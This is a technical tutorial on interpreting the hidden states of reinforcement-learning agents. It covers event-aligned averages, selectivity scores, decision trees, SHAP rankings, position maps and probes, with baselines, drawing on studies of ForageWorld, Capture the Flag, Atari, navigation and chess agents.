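"On screen" often means that an object's coordinates fall inside the viewing rectangle, whereas "visible" means that the observation shows it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also trained a ForageWorld agent that sees only the rows in front of it. If the log still used the full rectangle, it would count a cow behind the agent as on screen. A unit that responded perfectly to visible cows would then appear to miss some of them, while a unit that held a memory of cows would appear to respond only to what the agent currently sees.

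The fault produces rows with identical observations but different labels. The safest fix is to compute the label from the observation array.

### A model list of variables

The list of variables logged in ForageWorld is a good one to copy. It has 33 entries, and these five cover most of what an analysis of food, reward and position needs:

| Variable | Definition | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
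| Food animal on screen | Whether a cow is on screen now | The observation normally settles it |
| Distance to food animal | Squares across plus squares up or down to the nearest cow | The nearest cow may be one that the agent has never seen |
| Position | Coordinates from the arena's corner, and also from the starting point | Every episode starts at the centre, so the two differ only by a constant |
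| Value output | The network's own estimate of future reward | It comes from the network and is not simulator ground truth |
| Episode number | A random label for each episode | It has to be in every row |

Four of the other entries are timers that count towards the next change in health, food, water or energy. The agent's listed inputs include the levels but not the timers, so "steps until the next loss of food" could be a good test of memory. The list has no seed or step number, so a researcher copying it should add both.

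Simmons-Edler and colleagues acknowledge that they have incomplete locations for trees, rocks and lakes. Researchers can partly avoid this gap by logging every observation and the agent's position, then joining the views into a map of everything the agent has seen. That map would leave out terrain the agent never saw, but a study of memory for landmarks doesn't need that terrain.

### Labels from a game's memory

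The standard research emulator for Atari games gives access to the console's 128 bytes of working memory, but the games come with no list of variables. Anand and colleagues worked out which bytes mattered by reading annotated versions of the games' code. They used this to build the Atari Annotated RAM Interface, which supplies labels with every frame for 22 games. It has 308 labels in all, from 5 for Pitfall to 41 for Asteroids, including the positions of the player, enemies and balls, as well as scores, clocks and room numbers.

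Each label is one byte, a number from 0 to 255, and doesn't always correspond to a single quantity in the game. Tupper and Neshatian, in *Evaluating Learned State Representations for Atari*, note that games with scores above 255 spread the score over several bytes. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023), in *OCAtari*, found that many positions also need decoding. The games add offsets when they draw objects, and in Kangaroo the player's height is stored as a category.

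To find the relevant bytes, Delfosse and colleagues let people or agents play, tracked the objects in the picture by colour, and correlated each object's position with each of the 128 bytes. They also changed bytes one at a time and watched what happened on screen. Their software converts the bytes into a list of objects with positions and sizes.

It can produce this list from memory or from the picture, and the difference between the two is useful. Memory still contains the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man on frames where they blink out, and objects that something else covers. The picture-based list contains only what the game has drawn. Comparing the lists therefore identifies the frames on which an object exists but the agent can't see it. (Neither list contains the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, which isn't stored in the console's memory and which the software treats as background.)

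### Whose behaviour to record

The agent's own play is the natural choice to record, because it produces the hidden states that the network normally works with. But a competent agent avoids many situations and always encounters some things together, such as food and reward. Random actions break up some of these combinations but may never get past the opening of a game. Tupper and Neshatian recorded trained agents for that reason, but training doesn't guarantee progress. The trained agents that Anand and colleagues recorded scored zero on average in Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Venture. To add variety, Anand and colleagues replaced the trained agent's choice with a random action on a fifth of steps. They also recorded purely random play separately, and probe scores depend on which kind of play is used.

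A scripted route lets the researcher decide what happens, such as walking the agent past a cow and then keeping the cow out of view for exactly 5, 10 or 20 steps. The network still processes every observation, but the script overrides its actions. The resulting hidden states may be unlike any that the agent reaches by itself, so a negative result is hard to interpret. If the network receives its previous action as an input, as the Capture the Flag agent does, the script has to supply the executed action. The log should contain both the chosen and the executed action.

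Even in the agent's own play, some situations take up far more of the log than others. Trained ForageWorld agents sleep on about 26 per cent of steps and eat about once every 95 steps. An episode that reached the limit of 100,000 steps would contain roughly 1,050 meals and 26,000 nearly identical rows recorded during sleep. Agents that survive longer also contribute more rows. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues compared agents from different stages of training, they used only steps 1,000 to 6,000 in each arena, because agents from early in training died sooner.

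Storage is manageable for one episode but grows over many. Recording 512 units at 4 bytes each for 100,000 steps takes about 205 MB, and the 33 simulator variables add about 14 MB. Images can take far more space, since 100,000 full-size greyscale Atari frames take 3.4 GB before compression.

If replay works, researchers don't need to store all of this. They can run thousands of episodes and keep only the seeds, actions and simulator variables, then search those for rare events and replay the episodes that contain them to recover the activations. The replayed set should also include randomly chosen ordinary steps for comparison with the rare events. Some episodes should be held out to confirm the findings later.

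## Finding single units that follow an event

A researcher can check whether each unit's activation changes with an event. The ForageWorld agent's 512 recurrent units and 33 logged variables make 16,896 pairs, so some will score well by chance. The choice of score also matters, because some scores depend heavily on how common the event is.

### Average activation around an event

Let $h_t$ now stand for the activation of a single unit, and suppose that cows come into view at steps $t_1, \dots, t_n$. The unit's average activation $k$ steps after those moments (or before them, if $k$ is negative) is

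$$A(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_{t_i+k}.$$

If the unit responds to visible cows, $A(k)$ stays level while $k$ is negative and jumps at $k = 0$. A rise before $k = 0$ might reflect anticipation, or it might come from what the agent usually does before it meets a cow, such as waking up and setting off. Drawing the same curve around randomly chosen steps from the same episodes will reveal any drift unrelated to cows.

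The average can have a shape that no single event has. If a unit switches on abruptly, but after a delay that varies between one and ten steps, $A(k)$ rises gradually. Plotting a few dozen individual traces under the average is usually enough to reveal this. The later part of the curve is also hard to interpret, because fifteen steps after a cow appears the agent may have eaten it, may have lost sight of it, or may still be walking towards it. To find out whether the activation continues after the cow leaves the view, a researcher can align the traces on the moment it leaves, and average the traces for cows the agent ate separately from those for cows it left behind.

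### Difference of means, correlation and AUC

Most scores drop the timing and compare all the steps with the event to all the steps without it. Let $y = 1$ when food is in view and $y = 0$ otherwise. The difference of means is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[h \mid y=1] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid y=0].$$

Jaderberg and colleagues calculated this for every unit in both recurrent cores of their Capture the Flag agent. They drew the results for each game feature as a "neural response map", in which units that behave alike are close together.

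Since $\Delta$ is on the unit's own scale, comparing units requires dividing it by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the activation within each group (assumed here to be the same for both). The result is $d = \Delta/\sigma$. If the event occurs on a share $p$ of steps, the correlation between unit and event is

$$\rho = \frac{d\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{1 + d^2\,p(1-p)}}.$$

The AUC is the chance that a random step with food has a higher activation than a random step without it, counting ties as half:

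$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(h^{+} > h^{-}) + \tfrac12 P(h^{+} = h^{-}).$$

If the activations follow a normal distribution in each group, the AUC equals $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC well below 0.5 is as informative as one well above it, and means the activation falls when food is in view.

Now suppose food is in view 10 per cent of the time, and a unit's mean activation is one standard deviation higher when it is. The table compares this with a case where food is in view half the time and the unit behaves identically:

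| Measure | Food in view 10% of the time | Food in view 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, in standard deviations | 1 | 1 |
| AUC | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Correlation | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Accuracy with the best threshold | 90.1% | 69.1% |
| Accuracy of always answering "no" | 90% | 50% |

The accuracy of 90.1 per cent is almost uninformative, because always answering "no" would score 90 per cent. When food is rare, answering "yes" improves accuracy only if the activation makes food more likely than not, which here means an activation more than $0.5 + \ln 9 \approx 2.7$ standard deviations above the no-food mean. In 10,000 steps, 1,000 of them with food, that threshold catches about 45 of the food steps and raises about 31 false alarms, a gain of about 13 correct answers over always answering "no".

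A related problem is that correlation favours common events. A ForageWorld unit that separated sleeping (26 per cent of steps) from waking by one standard deviation would have a correlation of 0.40 with sleep. The food unit's correlation is only 0.29, although it separates food from no food equally well. AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it is better for comparing events, but it can make a unit seem more useful as a detector than it is. With a threshold halfway between the two means, the food unit flags 69 per cent of the steps with food in view, but only one in five of the steps it flags has food in view.

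All of these scores can miss a unit that responds in two directions. If the activation rises when a cow is on the left and falls by the same amount when it is on the right, then $\Delta$ and $\rho$ are zero and the AUC is 0.5, provided the two sides are equally common. Histograms of the activations would show two peaks when the event occurs and one when it doesn't.

### The one-split decision tree and the Capture the Flag neurons

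A one-split decision tree picks the unit for the researcher. It considers every unit and every threshold, and keeps the pair that best sorts the steps into those with the event and those without. A common criterion is the Gini impurity. For a group of steps in which a share $q$ has the event, this is $G = 2q(1-q)$, the chance that two steps drawn at random from the group have different labels. The tree chooses the split that minimises

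$$\frac{N_1}{N}G_1 + \frac{N_2}{N}G_2,$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of steps on each side of the threshold and $N$ is their total. It then gives the commoner answer on each side.

Jaderberg and colleagues applied this method to 100 episodes of 4,500 steps each, in which their agent played against scripted bots of medium skill. For each game feature, they fitted a one-split tree to predict the feature from the activations. If the tree was right on more than 97 per cent of the 450,000 steps, they called the unit it split on a distinctly selective neuron. The full agent had four of these neurons, while a simpler agent trained against copies of itself had two. One of the full agent's four was active if and only if the agent's teammate was holding the flag.

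Accuracy has the same weakness here as in the food example. If a feature is true less than 3 per cent of the time, a tree that always predicts "no" passes the 97 per cent criterion whichever unit it uses. For normally distributed activations, a unit needs a $d$ of about 3.8 to pass if the feature is true half the time and about 3.1 if it is true 10 per cent of the time. Below 3 per cent, even a unit with $d = 0$ passes. Accuracy can also hide a real relation. If food is in view 10 per cent of the time and $d = 1$, the best Gini split gives a threshold above which food is in view on a little over a quarter of steps, compared with about 6.5 per cent below it. "No" is still the more common answer on both sides, so the tree always predicts "no" and scores exactly 90 per cent. Averaging the accuracy on steps with the feature and the accuracy on steps without it avoids both problems, because a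 constant answer always scores 50 per cent.

The teammate neuron is probably not an artefact of a low base rate, because the feature was very likely true on far more than 3 per cent of steps. In the human tournament, two-agent teams captured on average 16 more flags per game than two-human teams. If the teammate carried half of those flags in 3 per cent of a five-minute game, which is nine seconds, it would have had about one second for each, too short to cross a map. This is only a rough check, because the agent played bots in the neuron analysis.

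It is harder to tell where the neuron gets its information. It may just be responding to the flag status shown on the screen. Jaderberg and colleagues measured which pixels most affected the activation of a similar neuron, one that encodes whether an opponent holds a flag. At first these pixels were on the opponent carrying the flag, then on both opponents, and then, once the flag was back at its base, on the on-screen information. This is only one situation, but it suggests that this neuron is a good detector of something visible and doesn't need memory.

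After 45,000 training games, the agent's hidden state already contained the information about the teammate, but spread over many units. By around 200,000 games, a single neuron carried it. Many units together can encode information very accurately even if each one is mediocre alone. Sixteen units with $d = 1$ and independent noise each have an AUC of 0.76, but their sum has $d = \sqrt{16} = 4$ and an AUC of about 0.998. A search for single units would miss such a code, so a negative result is weak evidence that the information is missing. The 97 per cent cut-off may also make the change look more sudden than it was, since a neuron that improves slowly from 96 to 98 per cent is counted only once it reaches the cut-off.

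### Giving a unit a name

The claim that a unit responds if and only if an event occurs must hold in every recorded situation, so a longer recording can change what the unit appears to represent. *DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) describes software that displays an agent's 128 memory units as a heat map over time, with simulator variables such as "item in field of view" underneath. A user can drag a variable over the heat map to look for units that change with it. The agent in the study had to collect four items in a fixed order, starting with a green armour and then a red one.

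One of three experts who tried the software found a unit that was negative until the green armour came into view and positive for the rest of the episode. He took it to encode "has seen the green armour". In another episode, the unit started near zero. That episode began with no armour in view, whereas the first had begun with the red armour in view, so he revised the label to "has seen an armour". The unit also stayed positive after the agent had collected the green armour and could still see the red one, so he added "has collected the green armour" to the label.

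The expert was right to keep checking, but a label that is extended to fit each new episode may end up only describing those episodes. Jaunet and colleagues present such findings as hints for forming hypotheses, which then need statistical evidence from elsewhere. A stricter procedure is to write the label down after a few episodes and count how often it fails in the rest.

### Ranking units with many trees

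A single split can't find a relation that involves several units. Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022), in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, instead used gradient-boosted trees, a series of decision trees each fitted to correct the errors of the trees before it. The agents moved through simulated rooms, some looking for an object such as a bowl and others heading for given coordinates. Well-trained agents rarely collide or revisit places, so the researchers made every network follow routes steered by a person who deliberately collided with things and revisited places. They fitted the trees to the recurrent units on 59 episodes and tested them on 42 others.

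They then needed to know which units the trees relied on, and for this they used SHAP values. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Suppose the trees give a 10 per cent chance that the target is visible when they know nothing about the current step. Knowing unit A's activation raises this to 50 per cent, knowing unit B's raises it to 30, and knowing both raises it to 90. If A comes first, A adds 40 points and B adds 40. If B comes first, B adds 20 and A adds 60. Averaged over the two orders, A's share is 50 points and B's is 30, which together make up the whole rise from 10 to 90. For $M$ units, the SHAP value of unit $i$ at one time step is

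$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_{R}\left[f(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - f(P_i^R)\right],$$

where $R$ runs over all possible orders, $P_i^R$ is the set of units that come before $i$ in that order, and $f(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the activations in $S$ are known. A unit's overall rank comes from the average size of $\phi_i$ over many steps, ignoring its sign.

In an agent that looked for objects, unit 10 ranked highest for target visibility and was more active when the target was visible. Unit 402 ranked highest for whether the space ahead was free and was more active when something blocked the way. The trees could use the whole recurrent layer, yet they predicted free space ahead with an AUC of only 0.75 and a correlation of 0.45. A single unit with $d = 1$ would predict this about as well if the way ahead were clear half the time.

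SHAP values describe the fitted trees, not the agent. If two units carry the same information, the trees may use only one of them, and the standard algorithm for trees then gives the other a value of zero. The ranking can also put a nearly constant unit first. In an agent that headed for coordinates, the top unit for distance from the starting point was unit 311, whose activation had a variance of $4.9\times10^{-9}$ over all the test episodes, or a standard deviation of about 0.00007.

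Dwivedi and colleagues suggest that the unit's changes may be too small to see on a plot, or that the trees combine it with other units, such as one that follows the distance to the target. The second explanation still requires unit 311 to vary, since a tree can't split on a constant. A tree uses only the order of the values, so it can split on a variation of 0.00007 as easily as on a variation of 1. AUC, correlation and $d$ also ignore scale, so any of them could have ranked this unit highly. The next layer of the agent's network does depend on scale, and would need a weight of about 1,400 on this unit for a typical fluctuation to change its input by 0.1. The unit may drift slightly from the start of each episode and so work as a clock, which would help to predict distance from the start. Plotting the unit against the step number would test that. Reporting the raw $\Delta$ next to any scale-free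 score would reveal units that vary this little.

The researchers also checked their rankings by fixing units at their average activation while the agent worked. In an agent that looked for objects, fixing the top ten units for target visibility made its paths much less efficient and had a larger effect than fixing 50 random units. Fixing the units for free space ahead also lowered efficiency but raised the success rate, possibly because the agent explored more. In the agent with unit 311, fixing the top 50 units for distance from the start cut success almost to zero. However, six of those units were also among the top 50 for distance to the target, and fixing only those six also caused a drastic drop, so the result doesn't prove that the agent relies on distance from the start.

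A search through logged variables can miss units that an agent relies on. In a last test, Dwivedi and colleagues removed half of the units that were not relevant to any of the variables the agent had learned. The success rate of the agent that navigated to coordinates fell from 87.9 to 57.8 per cent.

### Maps of activation by position

For position, the natural picture is a map of the unit's average activation at each place, like the maps that neuroscientists draw for place cells in rats. If $y_t$ is now the agent's position at step $t$ and $g(x, y_t)$ is a weight that shrinks with distance from the map point $x$, the map is

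$$m(x) = \frac{\sum_t g(x, y_t)\,h_t}{\sum_t g(x, y_t)}.$$

The denominator corrects for how much time the agent spent near each point. Where it is close to zero, the average comes from very few steps, so it is better to leave the map blank there.

Liu and Borisyuk (2023), in *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, drew such maps for a simulated version of the Morris water maze, an experiment in which a mouse swims in opaque water until it finds a hidden platform. Their formula divides by the total number of steps in the recording instead of the time spent near each point, so a unit with a constant positive activation would produce a map of where the agent had been, brightest along the routes it used most. They do note that the maps depend on the agent's paths, and that circling agents leave visible circles in them.

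The same dependence affects the score for how spatially organised a map is. The score is high when strongly positive points lie close to each other and strongly negative points do too. A map of the agent's routes might score well, because routes are continuous and the averaging smooths them further. Agents with higher scores swam directly to the platform somewhat more often. This could mean that better spatial coding helps navigation, but agents that swim directly also spend time in different places from agents that circle, which would change the maps even if the coding were the same.

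Researchers may also be tempted to pick the best-looking maps. Liu and Borisyuk chose which layer to study because its maps were the "most visually compelling". The layer has 16 units, and they examined ten agents at eight points in training, which makes 1,280 maps for each training condition. With that many maps, a few would look like place cells even if most showed no pattern. They partly guard against this by also reporting the average score over all units. Another safeguard is to choose units using half of the episodes and publish their maps from the other half. This removes most patterns caused by noise, but not those caused by the agent's habitual routes.

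### The microprocessor objection

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience methods to a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the processor of an early Atari console as it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and recorded all 3,510 transistors. They treated each switch from off to on like the firing of a nerve cell, and plotted how often each transistor switched against the brightness of the last pixel displayed.

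Jonas and Kording found a small number of transistors that seemed strongly tuned to the brightness of the pixel. Because they knew the chip's design, they could tell that the five they show have no direct connection with that brightness. They think the tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game. Someone who knew nothing about the chip might have named these "brightness transistors", and more data would not have helped, because the record was already complete.

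Removing single transistors was also misleading. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game when removed, because they perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that the game happens to need. It would be wrong to conclude from this that the chip contains a "Donkey Kong transistor".

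The objection applies directly to a "cow unit" in a simulated agent, where the records are just as complete and the plots just as persuasive. One reply is that the transistors' switching did vary with brightness, and the mistake would have been to infer their function from that. Jonas and Kording limit their criticism to methods "when used naïvely". A researcher who suspected that the stage of the game explained the tuning could have compared bright and dark pixels within a single stage. Someone studying a simulated agent can go further and show the agent the same scene with and without the cow.

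Single units are somewhat easier to interpret in a trained network than in a chip because the network's weights stay fixed. Whenever the cow unit's activation rises, it changes the next layer's inputs in the same direction. A processor can run any program, so the same adder may handle the score at one moment and a character's position at the next. Fixed weights make it more plausible that a unit has a stable role, but it may still have several.

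Jonas and Kording's standard of success is also open to question. They were looking for the kind of description that engineers have of a chip, which builds up from transistors to logic gates, adders and registers. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, a commentary on their study, points out that nobody knows whether the brain has such a hierarchy. Nobody knows whether a network that learned by trial and error has one either, since no engineer planned its structure. Even without such a description, a researcher may be able to find out whether the ForageWorld agent remembers a cow that has left its view.

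## Decoding a variable from the whole hidden state

A search for single units can miss information spread across many units, as with the sixteen mediocre units whose sum is an excellent detector. A probe can find this information because it reads all the units at once. But a probe with hundreds of inputs can also score well for reasons unrelated to anything the agent learned, and most of the work in probing is ruling those reasons out.

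### Logistic regression and ridge regression

For a yes-or-no event such as "there is a cow just outside the view", the usual probe is logistic regression. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

$$\hat y_t = \sigma(w^\top h_t + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Fitting the probe means choosing $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\sum_t c_t\left[y_t\log \hat y_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-\hat y_t)\right] + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

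where $y_t$ is 1 if the event occurs at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The sum grows quickly when the probe is confident and wrong. The last term is the regularisation, a penalty on large weights that makes it harder for the probe to fit accidents of the training data.

The factors $c_t$ set how much each step counts. If they all equal 1 and the event is rare, the probe can do well by giving a low probability at every step. A balanced probe sets $c_t = N/(2N_{y_t})$, where $N_{y_t}$ is the number of steps with the same label as step $t$. This gives steps with the event the same total weight as steps without it. The probe's probabilities then apply to data in which the event occurs half the time. If the event occurs on 1 per cent of steps, a balanced output of 0.9 corresponds to a true probability of about 0.08.

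For position, the target is a pair of coordinates $p_t$, and ridge regression minimises the squared error plus a similar penalty:

$$\sum_t \left\lVert p_t - (A h_t + b)\right\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert A\rVert^2$$

After subtracting the means from the activations and the positions, and stacking them into matrices $H$ and $P$ with one row per step, a computer can solve this directly:

$$A^\top = (H^\top H + \alpha I)^{-1}H^\top P$$

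Simmons-Edler and colleagues used this probe on the 512 recurrent units of their ForageWorld agent. Some units stay inactive for entire episodes, which can make $H^\top H$ singular, so the probe adds $\alpha I$ to make it invertible.

The penalty shrinks the weights of low-variance units most. If a unit varies independently of the others with variance $v$ over $N$ steps, ridge regression multiplies the weight it would otherwise get by $Nv/(Nv+\alpha)$. Unit 311 from the previous section, whose variance is $4.9\times10^{-9}$, would keep about 0.05 per cent of its weight if $N$ is 100,000 and $\alpha$ is 1. If the researcher first rescaled every unit to a standard deviation of 1, unit 311 would keep nearly all its weight. Rescaling makes sense when searching for any information at all, while leaving the scale alone favours variation large enough to affect the next layer. Either way, the researcher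 should choose the size of the penalty on a separate set of episodes, because choosing it on the test episodes makes the final score too high.

A probe can give a large weight to a unit that holds no information about the variable on its own, so the fitted weights don't reliably show where the information is. Suppose unit A carries the event variable plus some noise, and unit B carries only the same noise. The best probe subtracts B from A, so B gets a large weight. Simmons-Edler and colleagues compared the weights of probes for past and future positions and found that the probes relied on overlapping sets of units, with less overlap at longer offsets. They take this as evidence of functionally modular groups of units, but the weights could also differ because the two probes cancel different noise.

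### Splitting by whole episodes

Neighbouring steps in an episode are nearly identical. If a researcher randomly assigns individual steps to the training and test sets, almost every test step has a neighbour in the training set with a similar hidden state and the same label. The probe can then succeed by matching each test step to its neighbour.

The problem is worst for variables that never change within an episode, such as whether the nearest lake lies north of the starting point. Suppose each of 300 episodes leaves an arbitrary constant trace in the hidden state, perhaps from the terrain around the start. A linear probe with 512 weights can usually assign the right answer to each of the 300 traces, whatever the answers are. It would then be right on almost every random test step from the same 300 episodes but do no better than guessing on new ones.

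Each episode should go entirely into the training set or entirely into the test set. For the Capture the Flag agent, Jaderberg and colleagues used three-fold validation by episode. They divided the episodes into three groups and tested a probe on each group after fitting it on the other two. If the simulator reuses maps, all episodes on the same map have to go into the same group, or the probe can learn the map.

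### Scores

As with single units, the AUC does not show how many false alarms a probe would raise when the event is rare. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, does. Suppose an event occurs on 1 per cent of steps, the probe's output is normally distributed with the same spread on steps with and without the event, and the researcher sets the threshold to detect half of the occurrences. A probe with an AUC of 0.91 would then be right in about one alarm in seven, and a probe with an AUC of 0.70 in about one in 46. Reporting precision at a stated detection rate, along with the AUC, gives a fairer measure of how well a probe detects rare events.

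For position, the root-mean-square error is the easiest score to understand because it is in squares or metres:

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \lVert \hat p_t - p_t\rVert^2}$$

An error of ten squares may be large or small, depending on how far the agent moves. $R^2$ adjusts for this by measuring the share of the variation that the probe accounts for. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to that of a constant guess.

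### Baselines and what each one rules out

The minimum baseline for a probe is to always give the same answer. For an event, that answer is the more common label, and for position, it is the average position in the training episodes. A probe that beats this baseline has learned more than how often things happen.

A probe on the current observation can rule out that the agent is simply passing on what it sees. As the first section explained, this baseline needs a model strong enough to extract what the observation contains. Comparing a probe on the hidden state with one on the observation can still mislead, because the two inputs may contain different parts of the answer and score the same. A better comparison is between a probe on the observation and a probe on the observation and hidden state together. The difference between their average log losses on new episodes estimates $I(x_t; h_t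 \mid o_t)$, the information that the hidden state adds to the observation. Each loss (the first term of the logistic objective, per step, with every $c_t$ equal to 1) is an upper estimate of the uncertainty that the probe's inputs leave about the event, so a weak observation probe makes the agent's memory look better than it is, and a weak combined probe makes it look worse. Researchers have an incentive to tune the combined probe harder, but the observation probe needs at least as much effort.

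Memory can also be very short. If a cow left the view two steps ago, the last three observations are enough to work out which way it went. Giving the baseline a window of the agent's recent observations and actions controls for this short-term memory. The window's length must suit the claim being tested. A perfect baseline given the entire history could compute anything the network could, so beating an imperfect one would only show that the baseline was a poor model.

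*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) describes a family of tasks where we can work out exactly how much a window of recent symbols reveals. The agent faces a hidden automaton, a machine with a few states that moves between them as symbols arrive. The agent chooses the symbol on half of the steps, on average, and the environment picks one at random on the rest. The agent sees every symbol but never the machine's state, and it earns a reward only if the machine finishes in an accepting state. In the "parity" task, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. If any symbol before the window was random, the symbols inside the window give no information about the parity. A window baseline would then do no better than guessing, and a probe could succeed only if the network kept a running count. In another task, the state depends on whether the last symbol was a 0. That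 machine also has two states, but a window of one symbol is enough to determine which one it is in, so a high probe score would not show that the network remembers anything earlier.

An untrained network has the same structure as the agent but random weights. Random recurrent weights still mix the inputs and retain some information about them that fades over time, so a probe on an untrained network often does better than guessing. If a probe on the trained agent scores higher, the architecture alone can't explain its score. The untrained network should process the observations recorded from the trained agent. If the untrained network chooses the actions instead, it will encounter different situations, and the two scores will come from different data.

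If a researcher shuffles the labels across all steps, no probe can predict them better than chance on new episodes, however powerful it is. A score above chance therefore reveals a leak between training and test data, but a score at chance doesn't show whether the probe is too flexible. To test for that, Allchin uses a control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019 for probes of language models. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them, because nothing else connects a word to its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

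The equivalent for a foraging agent would be to give every square of the arena a random "yes" or "no" label and keep it fixed in all episodes. A probe that predicts these labels well on new episodes is flexible enough to memorise an answer for each square the agent can occupy. Its success on a real variable that depends on position, such as "the agent is in dangerous territory", would then be weak evidence that the network treats danger as a category. If the probe fails on the random labels but succeeds on the real ones, memorisation is a less likely explanation.

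An upper comparison is useful alongside these lower ones. Allchin trained networks of the same kind directly to predict the automaton's state, and they reached almost perfect accuracy. The architecture was therefore not the reason the probe failed on an agent trained by reward.

### Linear or nonlinear

A linear probe can fail even when the hidden state contains the information. For example, if two units each take the values 0 and 1 and the event occurs when they differ, a linear probe does no better than guessing, while a small neural network gets every case right.

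Position is a more realistic example. Converting a displacement from map coordinates to body-centred ones requires multiplying the coordinates by functions of the agent's heading. A linear probe can't do this, even if it can decode both the heading and the map displacement perfectly. Simmons-Edler and colleagues could decode map-based position from the ForageWorld agent but not body-centred position, and they describe this as a preference for the map-based form. But their only probe was ridge regression, which is linear, so the result is also consistent with an agent whose hidden state contains the information needed to compute both. The auxiliary loss also trained the agent to output map-based position, which favoured that form from the start.

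Pálsson and Björnsson, in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, designed a test that could reveal when a linear probe was wrong. They trained a network to compress a chess position from 768 numbers to 32 and then rebuild it, so any information in the rebuilt position must have passed through the 32 numbers. They compared a linear probe, a small neural network and a set of decision trees on questions such as whether White has a queen. As training went on, the linear probe's accuracy on the compressed layer levelled off and then fell, while its accuracy on the rebuilt position kept rising or stayed at 100 per cent. A researcher who used the linear probe only on the compressed layer would have concluded that the network was losing information about the queen. The neural-network probe followed the true trend more closely.

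Stronger probes may compute the variable themselves instead of reading it from the hidden state. A large enough network could work out "White has a queen" from the raw board, so its success on a hidden layer shows only that the layer hasn't destroyed the information. That is enough to support a claim that the information is present, and a nonlinear probe is the better choice for such claims if the observation baseline is equally strong. A linear probe is more relevant to claims about what the next layer could read in a single step. Running both takes little extra work, since the activations are already on disk.

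In Allchin's study the choice made almost no difference. The main part of it covers 153 randomly generated automata with three to seven states, and five training runs on each. The score is recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a constant answer that the probe achieves:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{accuracy of the most common state}}{1 - \text{accuracy of the most common state}}$$

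If the most common state accounts for 40 per cent of steps and the probe is right on 70 per cent, recovery is 0.5. Allchin counted an automaton as a failure if average recovery was below that. He repeated the analysis with a neural-network probe, and with symbols chosen at random instead of by the agent:

| Probe | Source of the symbols | Failures out of 153 | Shared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
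| Linear | Agent's own play | 106 | 106 |
| Neural network | Agent's own play | 103 | 103 |
| Linear | Random play | 112 | 102 |
| Neural network | Random play | 109 | 100 |

Only three failures disappeared with the stronger probe, so in most cases the linear probe had not missed a complicated code. A probe with one hidden layer could still miss some codes, but the networks that Allchin trained directly on the state show that the same architecture can represent the state in a readable form.

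The change to random play had a larger effect. Four of the original failures now passed, but ten automata that had passed on the agent's own play failed. According to Allchin, those ten had passed earlier because the agent's choices kept the automaton in a narrower range of states, which made decoding easier. Similarly, if a ForageWorld agent nearly always sleeps in one corner, a probe can score well on position during sleep by detecting sleep. Random play removes such habits, but, like scripted routes, it may produce hidden states that the agent would never reach by itself.

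The results also show that reward is no substitute for a probe, because an agent can hold the state and still act badly. In one task, where the symbols have to end with the sequence 1000, the probe's accuracy was 62 percentage points above that of a constant answer, yet the agent achieved only 41 per cent of the best possible success rate. High reward without the state was rare. Only two of the 106 failures reached at least 85 per cent of the best possible success rate.

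### A high score does not mean an important variable

Pálsson and Björnsson also tested whether probe accuracy indicates how much a network depends on a concept. They studied the neural network that the chess program Stockfish uses to evaluate positions. For each of six concepts, they trained a new network after removing every position with that concept from the training data. Each new network then played 9,000 games against the normal one. They measured the concept's importance by the loss in Elo points, the standard scale of playing strength.

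Networks trained without positions where only one side had a queen lost 31.6 points. The loss was 21.7 points for an advantage in bishop pairs and 10.0 for an advantage in knight pairs. For having exactly five pawns on dark squares, a concept chosen to be useless, the loss of 1.8 points was too small to distinguish from zero. The probes were about equally accurate for bishop pairs and knight pairs, even though bishop pairs mattered about twice as much. This isn't surprising, because both concepts are simple counts of pieces and the probes read a layer close to the input.

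Across the six concepts, the correlation between accuracy and importance was 0.69 for the linear probe and 0.73 for the neural-network probe. Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network barely changed these correlations, to 0.64 and 0.72, and Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the untrained baseline did not help. Subtracting the accuracy on the network trained without the concept raised them to 0.83 and 0.92. But with only six concepts, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.97, so we can't tell from these differences which method is best. The researchers also acknowledge that removing positions from the training data may remove other useful things. The evidence from the bishops and knights is more convincing. An untrained network is still the right comparison for measuring what training added to a layer, though this doesn't measure how much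 the network's play depends on what was added.

### Two hundred facts about Capture the Flag

Jaderberg and colleagues fitted a separate balanced logistic regression for each of their 200 game facts. The inputs were the hidden states of both recurrent cores in 4.5 million game situations, equivalent to 1,000 complete games. Each indoor game takes place on a newly generated map, so holding out entire games also means testing on new indoor maps.

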